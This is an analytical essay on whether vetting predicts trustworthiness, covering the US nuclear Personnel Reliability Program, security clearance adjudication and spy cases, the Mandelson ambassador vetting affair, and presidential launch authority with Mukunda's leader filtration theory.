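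The Navy later established that Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin. His shipmates knew a good deal of this, but none of it had reached his superiors. Jelly's fellow Marines had heard him talk of suicide and reincarnation, but they told investigators that he was always "joking around". In both cases continuous evaluation failed because the people who had the information did not pass it on. In Metcalf's case, however, the Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no fault with the screening, so there may have been nothing to report.

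Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. Many sailors drank heavily, and about 10% of military personnel admitted to drinking during work or just before it. If Bangor had suspended every heavy drinker who boasted, many of them would have been harmless. But an illegal gun and talk of being an assassin are much rarer, and suspending Drizpaul while investigating them would have done little harm.

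It is also hard to tell whether Bangor was worse than other bases or just unlucky. In 1989 the PRP covered 76,588 people. If one in 10,000 of them killed somebody each year, which was close to the national rate at the time, that would be seven or eight killers a year. At that rate, Bangor's certified staff would have included about one killer a decade, but there were two in seven months, not counting Pawlyk. However, Abrams wrote about Bangor because the cases had clustered there, and with enough bases a cluster will turn up somewhere by chance. None of the four used a nuclear weapon or is known to have tried.

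### Vague criteria and silent colleagues

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the programme soon afterwards. Their report, *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), is based on visits to only four sites. The auditors stopped there because the Defense Department was already revising its rules.

They found that certifying officials had little guidance on how recent or serious past misconduct had to be to disqualify someone. At one site, 6 of the 54 personnel files they read recorded drug use before joining the service. One man's file gave no details, but he had twice told medical staff that he had smoked marijuana 20 to 30 times at school. The officials may have had good reasons for certifying him and the others, but they had not written them down, so nobody could later check which reasons were good.

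The remedy was more specific criteria. The draft rules that GAO reviewed would have excused up to six experimental uses of marijuana, but no use of any other drug. Today's rules set no numerical limit and let the certifying official decide, with medical advice, how far earlier drug use affects reliability. A numerical limit treats people consistently, but those who know the limit can underreport their drug use to stay within it. Discretion lets an official consider the whole person, but two officials may reach opposite decisions about the same history.

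A senior Pentagon official told GAO that peer reporting was rarely a factor in alerting supervisors to problems, and the rules at the time did not require it. The Navy, which ran Bangor, also had no requirement to reinvestigate its people periodically, while the Army reinvestigated those in critical positions every five years. At some sites, the staff who gathered information from clinics and personnel offices had no formal training. The Defense Department has since changed its rules to address all of these problems, though requiring peer reporting does not guarantee that young service members will report their friends.

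### Cheating at Malmstrom

Two decades later, people again failed to report misconduct by their colleagues, this time on a larger scale. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug use. By the end of the month, they had implicated more than 90 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, some for cheating and others for knowing about it and not reporting it. The pass mark was 90%, but many officers believed their careers depended on perfect scores.

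About half of the 190 officers were involved in the cheating, so the explanation probably lies in the job, whereas a single cheat might have been a dishonest man the vetting had missed. The Air Force had put people it had certified as reliable into a system that rewarded perfect scores, and they adapted to it together. No check on individual character would have predicted this, because most of them had probably never faced the same pressure.

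Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered reviews of the whole nuclear force. Among other things, the reviews released in November 2014 criticised the burden of inspections and paperwork that had built up around the PRP. In its new manual, issued in January 2015, the Department of Defense makes commanders solely accountable for judging fitness and forbids the services to add their own requirements. The Department of the Air Force now tells commanders not to remove people solely to avoid risk.

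The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) gets much of its evidence from the people it judges. If commanders decertify everyone who admits to marital trouble or a month of poor sleep, people will stop admitting to such things, and the commanders will know less about those who remain. An unreliable crew member could do enormous harm, which would seem to justify wrongly removing a few reliable ones, but a somewhat more forgiving programme may catch more of the dangerous cases.

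### How much credit does vetting deserve?

No one is known to have used a US nuclear weapon without authority. This is the outcome that matters most, and it counts in favor of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), but two other safeguards operating at the same time may also explain it. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or able to launch one alone. Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code that higher authorities control.

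These safeguards can be very strong. When Abrams wrote, launching a land-based missile required four officers in two underground control centres to act, and any other centre in the squadron could send a command to stop the launch. He judged that psychological problems that made crews less efficient and reliable were a much greater danger than a serviceman running amok.

Suppose one in 1,000 certified people would take part in an unauthorised launch, and the military pairs people at random. The chance that both members of a pair would take part is then one in a million. If better vetting halved the share to one in 2,000, that chance would fall to one in four million. Vetting and the two-person rule therefore reinforce each other, and we cannot tell from the clean record how much each contributed.

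The calculation assumes that each person goes wrong independently of the other. The cheating at Malmstrom gives reason to doubt that assumption, because it shows that certified colleagues can go along with each other in breaking rules. Cheating on a test is still very different from launching a missile.

In 1991 the US Navy had no coded locks on its submarine missiles, and Abrams thought it could not have stopped a determined crew from firing them. No crew did, so coded locks alone cannot explain the absence of unauthorized launches. But a launch still needed the cooperation of several people, at least 30 according to the Navy, though others thought the number was lower.

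The table shows what Abrams had found about other nuclear powers as of 1991. He described the information as fragmentary.

| Country | Extra vetting for nuclear crews | Coded locks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The PRP | Not on the Navy's submarines and ships |
| Soviet Union | Probably similar to the PRP | On strategic weapons, uncertain for shorter-range ones |
| France | Security investigation and psychological test, with re-examination twice a year | Apparently |
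| Britain | None beyond the normal checks for military service | None |
| China | Background and political reliability | None known |

Britain had neither a special vetting programme nor coded locks, and there is no known case of unauthorised use there either. This shows that a country can have a clean record without a programme like the PRP. It doesn't prove that the PRP is useless, since Britain had far fewer weapons and so fewer opportunities for something to go wrong.

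The American record is also too short to be very reassuring. If we treat each year as one trial and assume that all years are alike, then by the rule of three, about 60 years without an unauthorised use rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above roughly one every 20 years. The record is therefore compatible with a rate of one every 30 years, which most people would consider intolerable.

Vetting gets a clearer test where one person can do the damage alone. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who served on a missile submarine, held PRP certification while selling secrets to the Soviet Union. According to Abrams, he led a spy ring that operated from 1968. Copying a document, unlike launching a missile, did not require a second person, and the vetting did not stop him. One case cannot show how often the PRP fails when people can act alone, but it does show that certification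 by itself is a weaker barrier than the record on launches suggests.

All the safeguards might also weaken together in a war or crisis, and the clean record comes almost entirely from calmer times. In the 1980s, the Defense Department described the PRP as a peacetime programme and accepted that following its procedures in war might be impractical. Abrams warned that commanders in a crisis might hand out the codes for shorter-range weapons early, to avoid delay if the order came. Unscreened people might then have worked with weapons that were already unlocked.

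### Restraint and willingness to fire

The military must guard against someone using a nuclear weapon without orders, but it also needs crews who will fire when they receive a valid order, since an enemy who doubted this might not be deterred. The Department of Defense therefore requires everyone in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) to have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", alongside emotional stability and sound judgement. The president, who would give the order to fire, is exempt from the programme. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

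The two requirements can conflict. Someone who hesitates over killing millions of people may be less likely both to misuse a weapon and to fire it on command. Commanders who remove hesitant people make the force more obedient, but they may also lose some of those most likely to question a mistaken order. That kind of judgement mattered in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip twice produced false warnings of a missile attack. Abrams notes that nothing worse happened because the officers on duty recognised the warnings as false.

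The decertification figures don't resolve this. Between 1978 and 1989, commanders removed 10,132 people for "poor attitude or lack of motivation", a category that could include both a bored guard and an officer with moral doubts about launching. The military can watch crews obey in exercises, but the crews may know or suspect that an exercise isn't real. No American missile crew has ever received a real order to launch a nuclear attack, so nobody knows how many of those certified as reliable would carry one out.

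## Do security clearances predict who will betray a trust?

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. The US government has cleared about four million people, far more than the Personnel Reliability Program ever covered. Vetting also matters more for clearances, because a spy like John Walker can often copy documents without a colleague's help.

### From questionnaire to decision

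An employer has to sponsor the applicant, who fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire about past homes and jobs, contacts abroad, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. Investigators check the answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. An adjudicator then reads the file and grants or refuses the clearance. The adjudicator usually knows the applicant only from the file, unlike the commander who certifies a missile officer and sees that officer regularly.

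Adjudicators throughout the government apply the same 13 guidelines, which date in their basic form from 1997. The current version took effect in 2017.

| Guideline | What the adjudicator worries about |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Sabotage, terrorism, or support for overthrowing the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that another state could use as leverage |
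| C. Foreign preference | Acts that put another country's interests first |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Crimes, or conduct that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, especially lying during the vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that leads to poor judgement |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drugs, or misuse of prescribed ones |
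| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offences, including some that never led to a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Earlier leaks, or carelessness with secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign interests that conflicts with the job |
| M. Use of information technology | Hacking and other misuse of computer systems |

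Under each guideline, some facts count against the applicant and others can outweigh them. Suppose two applicants each owe $40,000. One fell behind after a hospital bill and has kept to a repayment plan for a year, while the other lost the money gambling and ignores his creditors. An adjudicator might well clear the first and refuse the second.

The adjudicator then has to judge the "whole person", weighing the good in the file as well as the bad. Factors include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, why they did it, whether they have changed, and whether somebody could use it to pressure them. There is no points system. If doubt remains, the adjudicator should refuse, but adjudicators can grant a clearance while formally recording some remaining concern, which ODNI calls an exception. Applicants who are refused receive written reasons and can appeal.

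### A forecast made from past conduct

Officially, a clearance decision is a prediction. According to ODNI, adjudicators assess how likely a person is to attract foreign intelligence officers, disclose secrets on purpose or by accident, or otherwise harm national security. The US Supreme Court took the same view in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a labourer at a submarine refit facility who had convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun. The court described a clearance decision as an attempt to predict someone's behaviour, including under pressure, not a judgement on their character.

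An adjudicator can judge applicants only on their past. A 1995 presidential order requires evidence that the applicant has ten qualities, among them loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgement. ODNI points out that only one of the ten, US citizenship, can be verified directly. Under the guidelines, adjudicators therefore look at concrete behaviour instead. An adjudicator who refuses someone over unpaid debts is inferring that the debts show irresponsibility and that irresponsibility makes betrayal more likely, and either inference could be wrong.

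In practice, adjudicating a clearance is much like reaching a verdict on past conduct. The adjudicator asks whether the applicant did something, how bad it was and whether there was an excuse, and applicants who appeal mostly argue about those questions. This approach makes sense because it is much easier for someone to contest a claim that they hid a bank account than a claim that they have a 2% chance of becoming a spy.

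Clearance decisions are hard to score afterwards. Adjudicators do not record how likely they think each applicant is to leak, so nobody can check whether the people they worried about most turned out worst. If a cleared person later sells secrets, the adjudicator can fairly reply that the risk looked acceptable at the time and that some acceptable risks go wrong. ODNI expects adjudicators to be unbiased, objective and competent, but does not expect them to admit only the trustworthy. An outsider can judge whether they meet that standard without knowing how anyone behaved later.

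### The study nobody has done

A direct test of the guidelines would be to keep investigators' findings on a large group of applicants and check years later which of them had mishandled secrets. A 2009 literature review for the US intelligence director's office found no study that had done this.

Without such a study, the case for a guideline has to rest on less direct evidence. Studies of people already caught can show that many spies had money trouble, but not how many of their loyal colleagues had just as much. Research on other misconduct, such as whether heavy drinkers commit more crimes, is even less direct. It often has large samples and proper comparison groups, but few of the people studied ever had access to classified information.

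ODNI drew on a review of the social science and on discussions among outside academics and among security professionals, and concluded that the guidelines were sound but needed some updating. "Sound" here means that they fit what researchers know about crime, drinking and debt, and what experienced staff believe. That fit gives the guidelines some support, but even experienced adjudicators almost never learn how the people they refused would have behaved.

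Nobody appears to have published the missing study since, partly because espionage is so rare. Katherine Herbig, who studied American spies for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, counted 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. If three people in four million turn to spying each year, researchers who followed 100,000 cleared people for a decade would expect to find about one spy and have nearly an even chance of finding none.

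Researchers could get enough cases to analyse by studying something more common than betrayal, such as security violations or misconduct at work. But people who leave a safe unlocked may have little in common with people who sell its contents, so findings about the first group may not apply to the second.

### Would psychological tests help?

The guidelines mostly concern what applicants have done. Psychological tests might measure what they are like, and the Defense Department asked PERSEREC whether it should test every military, civilian and contractor applicant. Baweja, McGrath and colleagues judged that this would be premature in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (2019).

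One study drew on the unclassified research and telephone interviews with nine specialists, eight of them clinical psychologists. It found solid evidence that some characteristics are related to attacks by insiders, people who misuse access that an organisation has legitimately given them. These characteristics include narcissism, a tendency to manipulate others, a lack of empathy, a tendency to anger and resentment, poor social skills, and some mental illnesses, such as psychosis.

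Testing for a trait can be inadvisable even when there is solid evidence linking it to betrayal. The trait can be much more common among traitors than among other people and still be nearly useless for picking them out, because traitors are so rare that most people who have it are loyal, as are most people who fail a polygraph. Baweja and colleagues quote Shaw and Sellers' observation that only a small minority of people with these characteristics ever become insider threats, and only after further stress. In Shaw and Sellers' model, a vulnerable person meets a personal crisis, starts behaving in ways that worry colleagues, and works for an organisation that handles it badly, but a test at the time of application can detect only the vulnerability.

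The research behind the link is also fairly weak. Much of it consists of case studies, often with psychological assessments made after the person was caught. A psychologist who knows that a man sold secrets may judge him to be narcissistic, even if his former colleagues had thought he was confident.

Proper assessment also needs skilled clinicians and a lot of time. Applicants want the job, so many will misrepresent themselves. Baweja and colleagues recommended tests with built-in scales for detecting untruthful answers. These help catch an applicant who claims to have no faults, but they are presumably less useful against one who admits to a few harmless ones. Testing everybody might also damage morale and put off good recruits.

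All nine specialists nevertheless thought the department should test more people than it did. None wanted to test everyone, even though most belonged to the profession that would do the testing. Baweja and colleagues advised starting with the jobs where a bad choice would do the most harm, and using a first assessment to decide who needs a full examination. The Energy Department already goes further in its Human Reliability Program, which gives applicants and employees an interview, cognitive tests and a questionnaire about mental disorders.

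Baweja and colleagues also recommended examining employees later in their careers if coworkers or supervisors report a concern, because a person's risk changes over time.

### Spies who had passed the check

Most of the spies in Herbig's studies held clearances when they spied, and few had taken their jobs in order to spy. This is weaker evidence that clearances fail than is often assumed, because people without clearances have few secrets to sell. Even if vetting kept out nine in ten would-be spies, most known spies would still have clearances, because those who got through would be the ones with access to secrets.

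The timing is more informative, because a better entry check might not have caught someone who turned after being cleared. But some spies are recruited before they apply. Glenn Duffie Shriver took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and then applied to the CIA, but never joined. Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied there for 16 years. Both were concealing something that investigators could have found when they applied, but investigators found it only in Shriver's case.

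Aldrich Ames had nothing of the kind to hide when the CIA hired him in 1962. His father had worked for the agency, and Ames worked there for more than 20 years before he betrayed it. In those years he drank heavily, and he once left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. By 1985 a divorce and an expensive new relationship had left him in debt. That April he sold information to the Soviet embassy in Washington for $50,000. In June he handed over the names of nearly all the Soviet agents he knew to be working for the CIA and the FBI. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten people as a result.

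The CIA had several later chances to catch Ames. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague reported that he seemed to have come into money. Ames had told people that his wife's family in Colombia was rich. An investigator began looking into his finances, but the agency sent the investigator on a training course and assigned nobody else to the work in the meantime. The FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994.

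It would be unfair to blame whoever cleared Ames in 1962. His drinking and divorce were weak clues, since plenty of loyal CIA officers drank and divorced. His house was a stronger one, because very few civil servants pay half a million dollars in cash for a home, and investigators could have checked his story that the money came from his wife's family. By then Ames had held a clearance for 27 years, and his colleagues had little reason to think he still had to prove himself.

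### Checking people after they are cleared

The presidential order of 1995, partly a response to Ames, required people with access to classified information to let investigators see their financial and travel records. For most clearance holders, however, the main safeguard was still a new investigation about every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. Someone could go bankrupt, get arrested or start spying a week after one investigation and not be looked at again until the next.

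A 2013 case showed the danger of these gaps. Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a Secret clearance, told Rhode Island police that he was hearing voices and that people were following him. The police told the Navy, but he kept his clearance. About six weeks later, he shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard.

The government has since moved to continuous evaluation, checks that continue after it grants access. Officials usually call the current form "continuous vetting". Computers regularly search records of arrests, debts, suspicious payments and foreign travel for everyone enrolled. An analyst confirms that anything found concerns the right person, and an adjudicator can reconsider the clearance if the finding is serious. The Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce by late 2021. By 2026 these checks had largely replaced periodic reinvestigation, and agencies were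 extending them to employees in sensitive jobs that involve no classified information.

Continuous evaluation might well have caught Ames earlier, because large cash deposits leave records. It is much less useful against someone whose misconduct leaves no trace outside the office. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. He had no sudden debts or wealth to set off an alert. Like Drizpaul's shipmates at Bangor, the people who worked beside Teixeira had the useful information. An Air Force inquiry found that his superiors had seen him taking notes on classified material and reading intelligence he did not need for his job, and that some had deliberately not reported all they knew.

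These checks could also supply some of the evidence that was missing in 2009. Agencies now have files on what investigators knew when they cleared someone, and dated records of what happened to that person afterwards. A researcher with access to both could test whether old debts, for example, predict later trouble. The results would partly reflect what the computer checks are designed to detect, since people with old debts will probably have new ones whether or not they leak anything. The results would also exclude everyone who was refused a clearance.

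### The ambassador who was announced first

All these checks depend on somebody still being able to reject the candidate. Rejecting Peter Mandelson, Britain's ambassador to Washington for most of 2025, had become very difficult by the time he was vetted.

British ambassadors do not normally need vetting for the job. Most come from the Foreign Office's own staff and already hold "developed vetting", a high level of clearance, according to evidence from Sir Olly Robbins, then the department's top official, published by UK Parliament. Mandelson was a politician, and in November 2024 the head of the civil service, Simon Case, advised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, that the safest course with a political appointee was to obtain clearance before announcing the appointment. Starmer received a separate civil service report on the risks to the government's reputation. He announced the appointment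 on 20 December, before any vetting.

Officials then discussed whether to vet Mandelson at all, since he was a member of the House of Lords. They disagree about who had doubts. Robbins said in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that he had learned on arrival that the Cabinet Office thought vetting unnecessary and the Foreign Office had insisted on it. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) also records that Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's top official, told MPs two days later that emails showed a Cabinet Office security official advising the Foreign Office to go ahead with it. A Foreign Office letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), suggests that officials on both sides had questioned the need at some point. Officials settled the matter on 23 December. In the meantime, the Foreign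 Office let Mandelson into its main building unaccompanied and gave him access to information up to Secret level.

By the time Robbins took over on 20 January 2025, the king had approved the appointment and the US government had accepted it. Robbins told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the prime minister's office kept ringing to ask when the clearance would come through, but never asked whether it would.

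On 28 January the vetting agency, UK Security Vetting, sent the Foreign Office a summary of about ten pages. It rated the case a "high concern" and recommended "clearance denied or withdrawn". The next day the Foreign Office's director of security, Ian Collard, briefed Robbins orally. Beyond the Vote reports that Collard had not read the summary either, because his own staff had briefed him orally. Robbins remembered hearing that the case was borderline, that the agency was "leaning against" clearance, and that the department's security staff believed they could manage the risks. The Foreign Office granted the clearance with conditions.

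Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025, after newly released emails revealed how close Mandelson had been to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to The Standard's *Mandelson appointment as US envoy disastrous for UK committee*. The agency's advice remained secret until the following spring, when Little found it while collecting papers that Parliament had demanded, and told Starmer on 14 April 2026. *The Guardian* published the story two days later, and Starmer dismissed Robbins.

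### Was the advice overruled?

In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Starmer told MPs on 20 April that he would not have gone ahead if he had known of the recommendation. Robbins replied the next day that nobody had overruled anything. He told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the vetting agency advises the Foreign Office, which decides whether it can manage the risks, and that the agency does not pass or fail the department's candidates.

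Robbins was right about the procedure. Little confirmed to the Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency's recommendations bind some departments but not the Foreign Office, and she thought officials had followed due process. Some evidence also supports Robbins's memory of the briefing. MPs found it hard to see how a recommendation to refuse had become a "borderline" case, but the agency apparently called it "very borderline" in its own summary.

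Even so, the procedure worked poorly as a check. The agency had put its concerns in writing, but neither of the two most senior people involved read them. A warning tends to get milder each time someone passes it on by word of mouth, particularly if the listener's office has been taking calls from the prime minister's staff. Robbins considered this normal. He said that in 25 years as a civil servant he had never seen any of the agency's documents except forms he had filled in himself, because candidates will confide in vetters only if they trust them to keep the details private.

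Confidentiality is a good reason to keep the details of vetting from a prime minister, but a weaker reason to keep the recommendation from him, since he can be told that the vetters advise against an appointment without being told why. Robbins disagreed, arguing that telling ministers would have shifted his responsibility on to them. As a result, nobody considered the political and security questions together while it was still easy to choose someone else. Starmer had weighed Mandelson's political value against his reputation without the security advice, and the security officials then weighed the security risks on the understanding that the choice of ambassador was already made.

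We cannot be sure that Starmer would have dropped Mandelson. By the time he said he would have, the appointment had become a scandal and it would have been awkward to say anything else. He had already gone ahead with the appointment despite a report on the reputational risks and advice to do the vetting first.

### What the announcement changed

Robbins said he would have granted the clearance regardless of when the vetting took place, and Collard felt the pressure but did not believe it affected his professional judgement. Both may be right, but announcing a candidate before vetting changes the decision even for an official who is immune to pressure, because refusing clearance then has worse consequences.

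As with the polygraph, the threshold for refusing someone should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that, when the vetting is private, accepting an untrustworthy candidate does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a trustworthy one. The agency should refuse anyone whose odds of being untrustworthy are higher than 1 to 100. Now suppose that the candidate has been publicly announced, and that a refusal would do ten times as much harm because it would embarrass the government and offend an ally. The threshold rises to 1 to 10. A candidate with odds of 1 to 50, who would have been refused in private, is now accepted even though the agency has learned nothing reassuring about them.

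Robbins acknowledged to the Foreign Affairs Committee that refusing Mandelson clearance would have damaged relations with the United States and left ministers with a very difficult problem. He said he kept this out of his decision. Either he ignored a real harm, or the announcement had made the check more lenient. It is much better not to put an official in that position.

Announcing an appointment also makes conditions more attractive than refusal, because the appointment can still go ahead. But conditions only work if somebody enforces them, and the appointee may outrank the enforcers. In November 2026 the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Emily Thornberry, was still asking which meetings and papers officials had kept from Mandelson. In *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), she also asked how he had been able to hold unrecorded meetings with Palantir, a client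 of a consultancy in which he still had a stake.

Political appointees to diplomatic posts must now pass vetting before they are announced, and the government has suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule the vetting agency's recommendations, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The suspension may go too far, since it leaves the department less room to correct overly cautious recommendations. Ministers have put off wider changes until they publish a review of vetting by Sir Adrian Fulford, a former judge. The review was due in the summer but was still unpublished in late November.

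Until the government discloses what the vetting agency's concerns were, outsiders cannot tell whether it predicted anything correctly in this case. The agency advised against a man whom Prime Minister Keir Starmer later had to dismiss over Epstein, but Robbins said he had been told that the agency's concerns were about something else.

The Foreign Office may have better evidence on that question than a single scandal. It went against the agency's recommendations more than once a month, according to the letter summarised by Beyond the Vote. Some of those decisions presumably cleared people the agency would have refused, and those people are a comparison group that vetting almost never has. They would be an imperfect sample, since the department chose cases it thought it could manage and attached conditions to some. But if they caused no more trouble than their colleagues, that would be a reason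 to doubt the agency's warnings. The Foreign Office has no comprehensive figures on these decisions, according to the same letter.

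## Does a career before office predict how a head of state will rule?

The president of the United States can read any secret the government holds and order a nuclear attack, but does not have to pass a clearance investigation or the Personnel Reliability Program. A Congressional Research Service report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists attributes this to the Constitution, which sets the criteria for the office and would have to be amended to add another, such as holding a clearance. A president must be at least 35, a natural-born citizen and a resident of the country for 14 years. Voters have to judge everything else, and much of their evidence is what the candidate did in smaller jobs.

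### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering was an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam. In 1973, while training as a missile officer, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, he had assumed that some check would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

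The Air Force took Hering off the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes this as an immediate response to the question, while the historian Wellerstein's *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017) attributes it to Hering's persistence when the answers did not satisfy him. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to obey only lawful orders. The Air Force answered that how to recognise one was beyond his "need to know". After two years of failed appeals, he left the service and became a long-haul truck driver. Decades later he told Slate that he would ask the question again, but that he had perhaps not been a good match for the job.

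He may have been right on both counts. Deterrence depends on crews who fire when ordered, but someone should be able to answer Hering's question, and Wellerstein found no one whose job it is. Under Air Force doctrine, the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders and then the crews. William Perry, a former defense secretary, told Wellerstein that the defense secretary can advise against an order but cannot block it. According to Slate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly sent word during Watergate that anyone who received unusual orders from Richard Nixon should check with him first, though by Perry's account he had no authority to block those orders.

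### Who would certify the president?

The democratic argument for the exemption is that nobody is in a position to certify the president. Examiners would not be independent if the president could dismiss them, but if the president could not, an unelected panel could overturn an election. The clearance system also rests on an executive order, which the president can change at will.

Civilian control of the military is another reason. *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, an article in an Air Force journal, recounts that Harry Truman signed a policy in 1948 that reserved decisions on atomic weapons to the president. A general who could declare the president unfit to order their use would in effect be making that decision himself.

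Psychiatric screening of candidates also has a poor history. During the 1964 campaign, the magazine *Fact* polled psychiatrists on whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was fit for office, though hardly any of them can have examined him. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages, according to *Assessing Presidential Character* (George, 1974). In 1968, the magazine's publisher announced that more than 2,000 psychiatrists had answered questions about President Lyndon Johnson.

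These are good reasons not to let officials veto the voters' choice. But voters can't demand a candidate's medical records or interview former colleagues in private. A commander can also suspend a missile officer the same day, whereas an elected president stays for four years. The 25th Amendment lets the vice-president, with a majority of the cabinet, take over from a president who cannot do the job, but invoking it takes far longer than launching a missile.

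The argument also doesn't justify letting one person launch alone. Andreasen and Lake, two former national security officials, urged Congress to stop presidents from launching a first strike without consultation or congressional authority. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, which opposes such limits, argues that a president would discuss the attack with the defense secretary and senior commanders, and that the process includes legal advice. But those people can only advise. Wellerstein expects somebody would find a way to avoid carrying out an obviously deranged order. He worries more about a rash order from a sane president, which a psychiatric check would not catch.

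### Leader filtration theory

If the danger is poor judgement rather than madness, a candidate's political career might be better evidence than a medical examination. In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, the political scientist Gautam Mukunda first developed a theory of what such careers can show.

The theory starts with a varied pool of people who want to lead. Over many years, party leaders and senior colleagues promote those who meet their standards and drop the rest. Mukunda told Koch (2012), in *The making of a stellar president*, that the survivors also adapt to what their superiors want. By the end, the finalists are so alike that it hardly matters which of them gets the job. Mukunda calls the winner a filtered leader.

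Other leaders bypass this process, for example by inheriting the job, winning an election after a short career, or succeeding someone who has died. Because nobody has screened out the unusual ones, an unfiltered leader may be very different from the person who nearly got the job. If laws, colleagues and circumstances allow them enough freedom, such leaders will do things that no other plausible candidate would have done.

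Mukunda measures a leader's impact by comparison with the likely alternative. Franklin Roosevelt's decision to ask for war against Japan after Pearl Harbor counts for little, because any president would have done the same. The decisions that count are those most experts would have advised against. These usually turn out badly, since there is often a good reason nobody else would make them, but a few are brilliant. Mukunda therefore predicts that unfiltered leaders will be over-represented among both the best and the worst leaders.

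A long career does not by itself make a leader filtered. Mukunda classes Neville Chamberlain as filtered and Winston Churchill as unfiltered, although Churchill first entered Parliament 40 years before he became prime minister. His party's leaders had plenty of time to assess him, but they kept him out of government for most of the 1930s, and he came to power only because of the war.

### The test on 40 presidents

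Mukunda tested the theory on 40 US presidents and classed 19 as unfiltered, according to NPR's *Decision Time* (2012). He found at most three unfiltered British prime ministers since 1832. *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012) reports that the dividing line for presidents was eight years of national political experience in elective office. Mukunda then combined historians' rankings into a single list. The table is derived from the totals and names in these two accounts.

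| Place in the ranking | Unfiltered presidents | Filtered presidents |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Middle 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Bottom 10 | 8 | 2 |

The seven at the top were Lincoln, both Roosevelts, Washington, Wilson, Eisenhower and Polk. The eight at the bottom were Harding, Pierce, Andrew Johnson, George W. Bush, Grant, Fillmore, Tyler and Coolidge.

Forty presidents is a small sample, but the pattern is strong. Random assignment of the 19 "unfiltered" labels would put 15 or more in the top or bottom ten only about once in 1,600 tries. Mukunda himself told Koch that with so few presidents it is easy to mistake unconnected events for a trend. In his thesis he therefore also studied eight leaders from dictatorships, armies, business and science, and classed all eight as unfiltered. But he picked people already famous for their impact, so the exercise cannot show how many unfiltered leaders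 turned out to be ordinary.

The classification is a bigger problem. Polk had spent 14 years in the House of Representatives, and Tyler, Pierce, Fillmore and Andrew Johnson had also served more than eight years in national elective office. Bill Clinton had served none, yet NPR reports that Mukunda counts him as filtered, so eight years in national elective office cannot be the whole rule.

Tyler, Fillmore and Johnson are exceptions because they took office when a president died, and Polk and Pierce because deadlocked conventions chose them as compromise candidates. Truman also succeeded a dead president, but Mukunda classes him as filtered because party leaders had chosen him with the succession in mind. Such judgements are reasonable, but Mukunda made them knowing how each presidency had turned out. If the five exceptions were classed as filtered and nothing else changed, unfiltered presidents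 would hold 10 of the 20 extreme places instead of 15. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about once in 20 tries.

The rankings are also subjective. A commentary from UCF traces them to 1948, when the historian Arthur Schlesinger Sr. asked experts to sort presidents into categories from "great" to "failure". The broadcaster C-SPAN now asks for scores from 1 to 10 on matters such as crisis leadership, without defining these terms. Opinions also change over time. In C-SPAN's surveys, Grant rose from 33rd in 2000 to 20th in 2021, while Wilson fell from 6th to 13th.

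Historians' bias towards drama might produce Mukunda's pattern, though careless scoring alone would not, since random errors would affect filtered and unfiltered presidents alike. Historians may give extreme marks to presidents who governed in a war or depression, and a country in trouble may be readier to elect an outsider. The crisis would then explain both the outsider's election and the extreme mark. Mukunda told Koch that an event such as a recession shifts the odds of getting an extreme leader only a little.

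### Lincoln and Seward

Abraham Lincoln is a hard case for anyone who wants to choose presidents by their careers. Before 1860 he had served one two-year term in Congress, while William Seward, his main rival for the Republican nomination, had served two terms as governor and two as senator. An employer comparing their records would have hired Seward, but NPR recounts that Lincoln's campaign printed fake convention tickets and packed the hall with supporters chosen for their loud voices.

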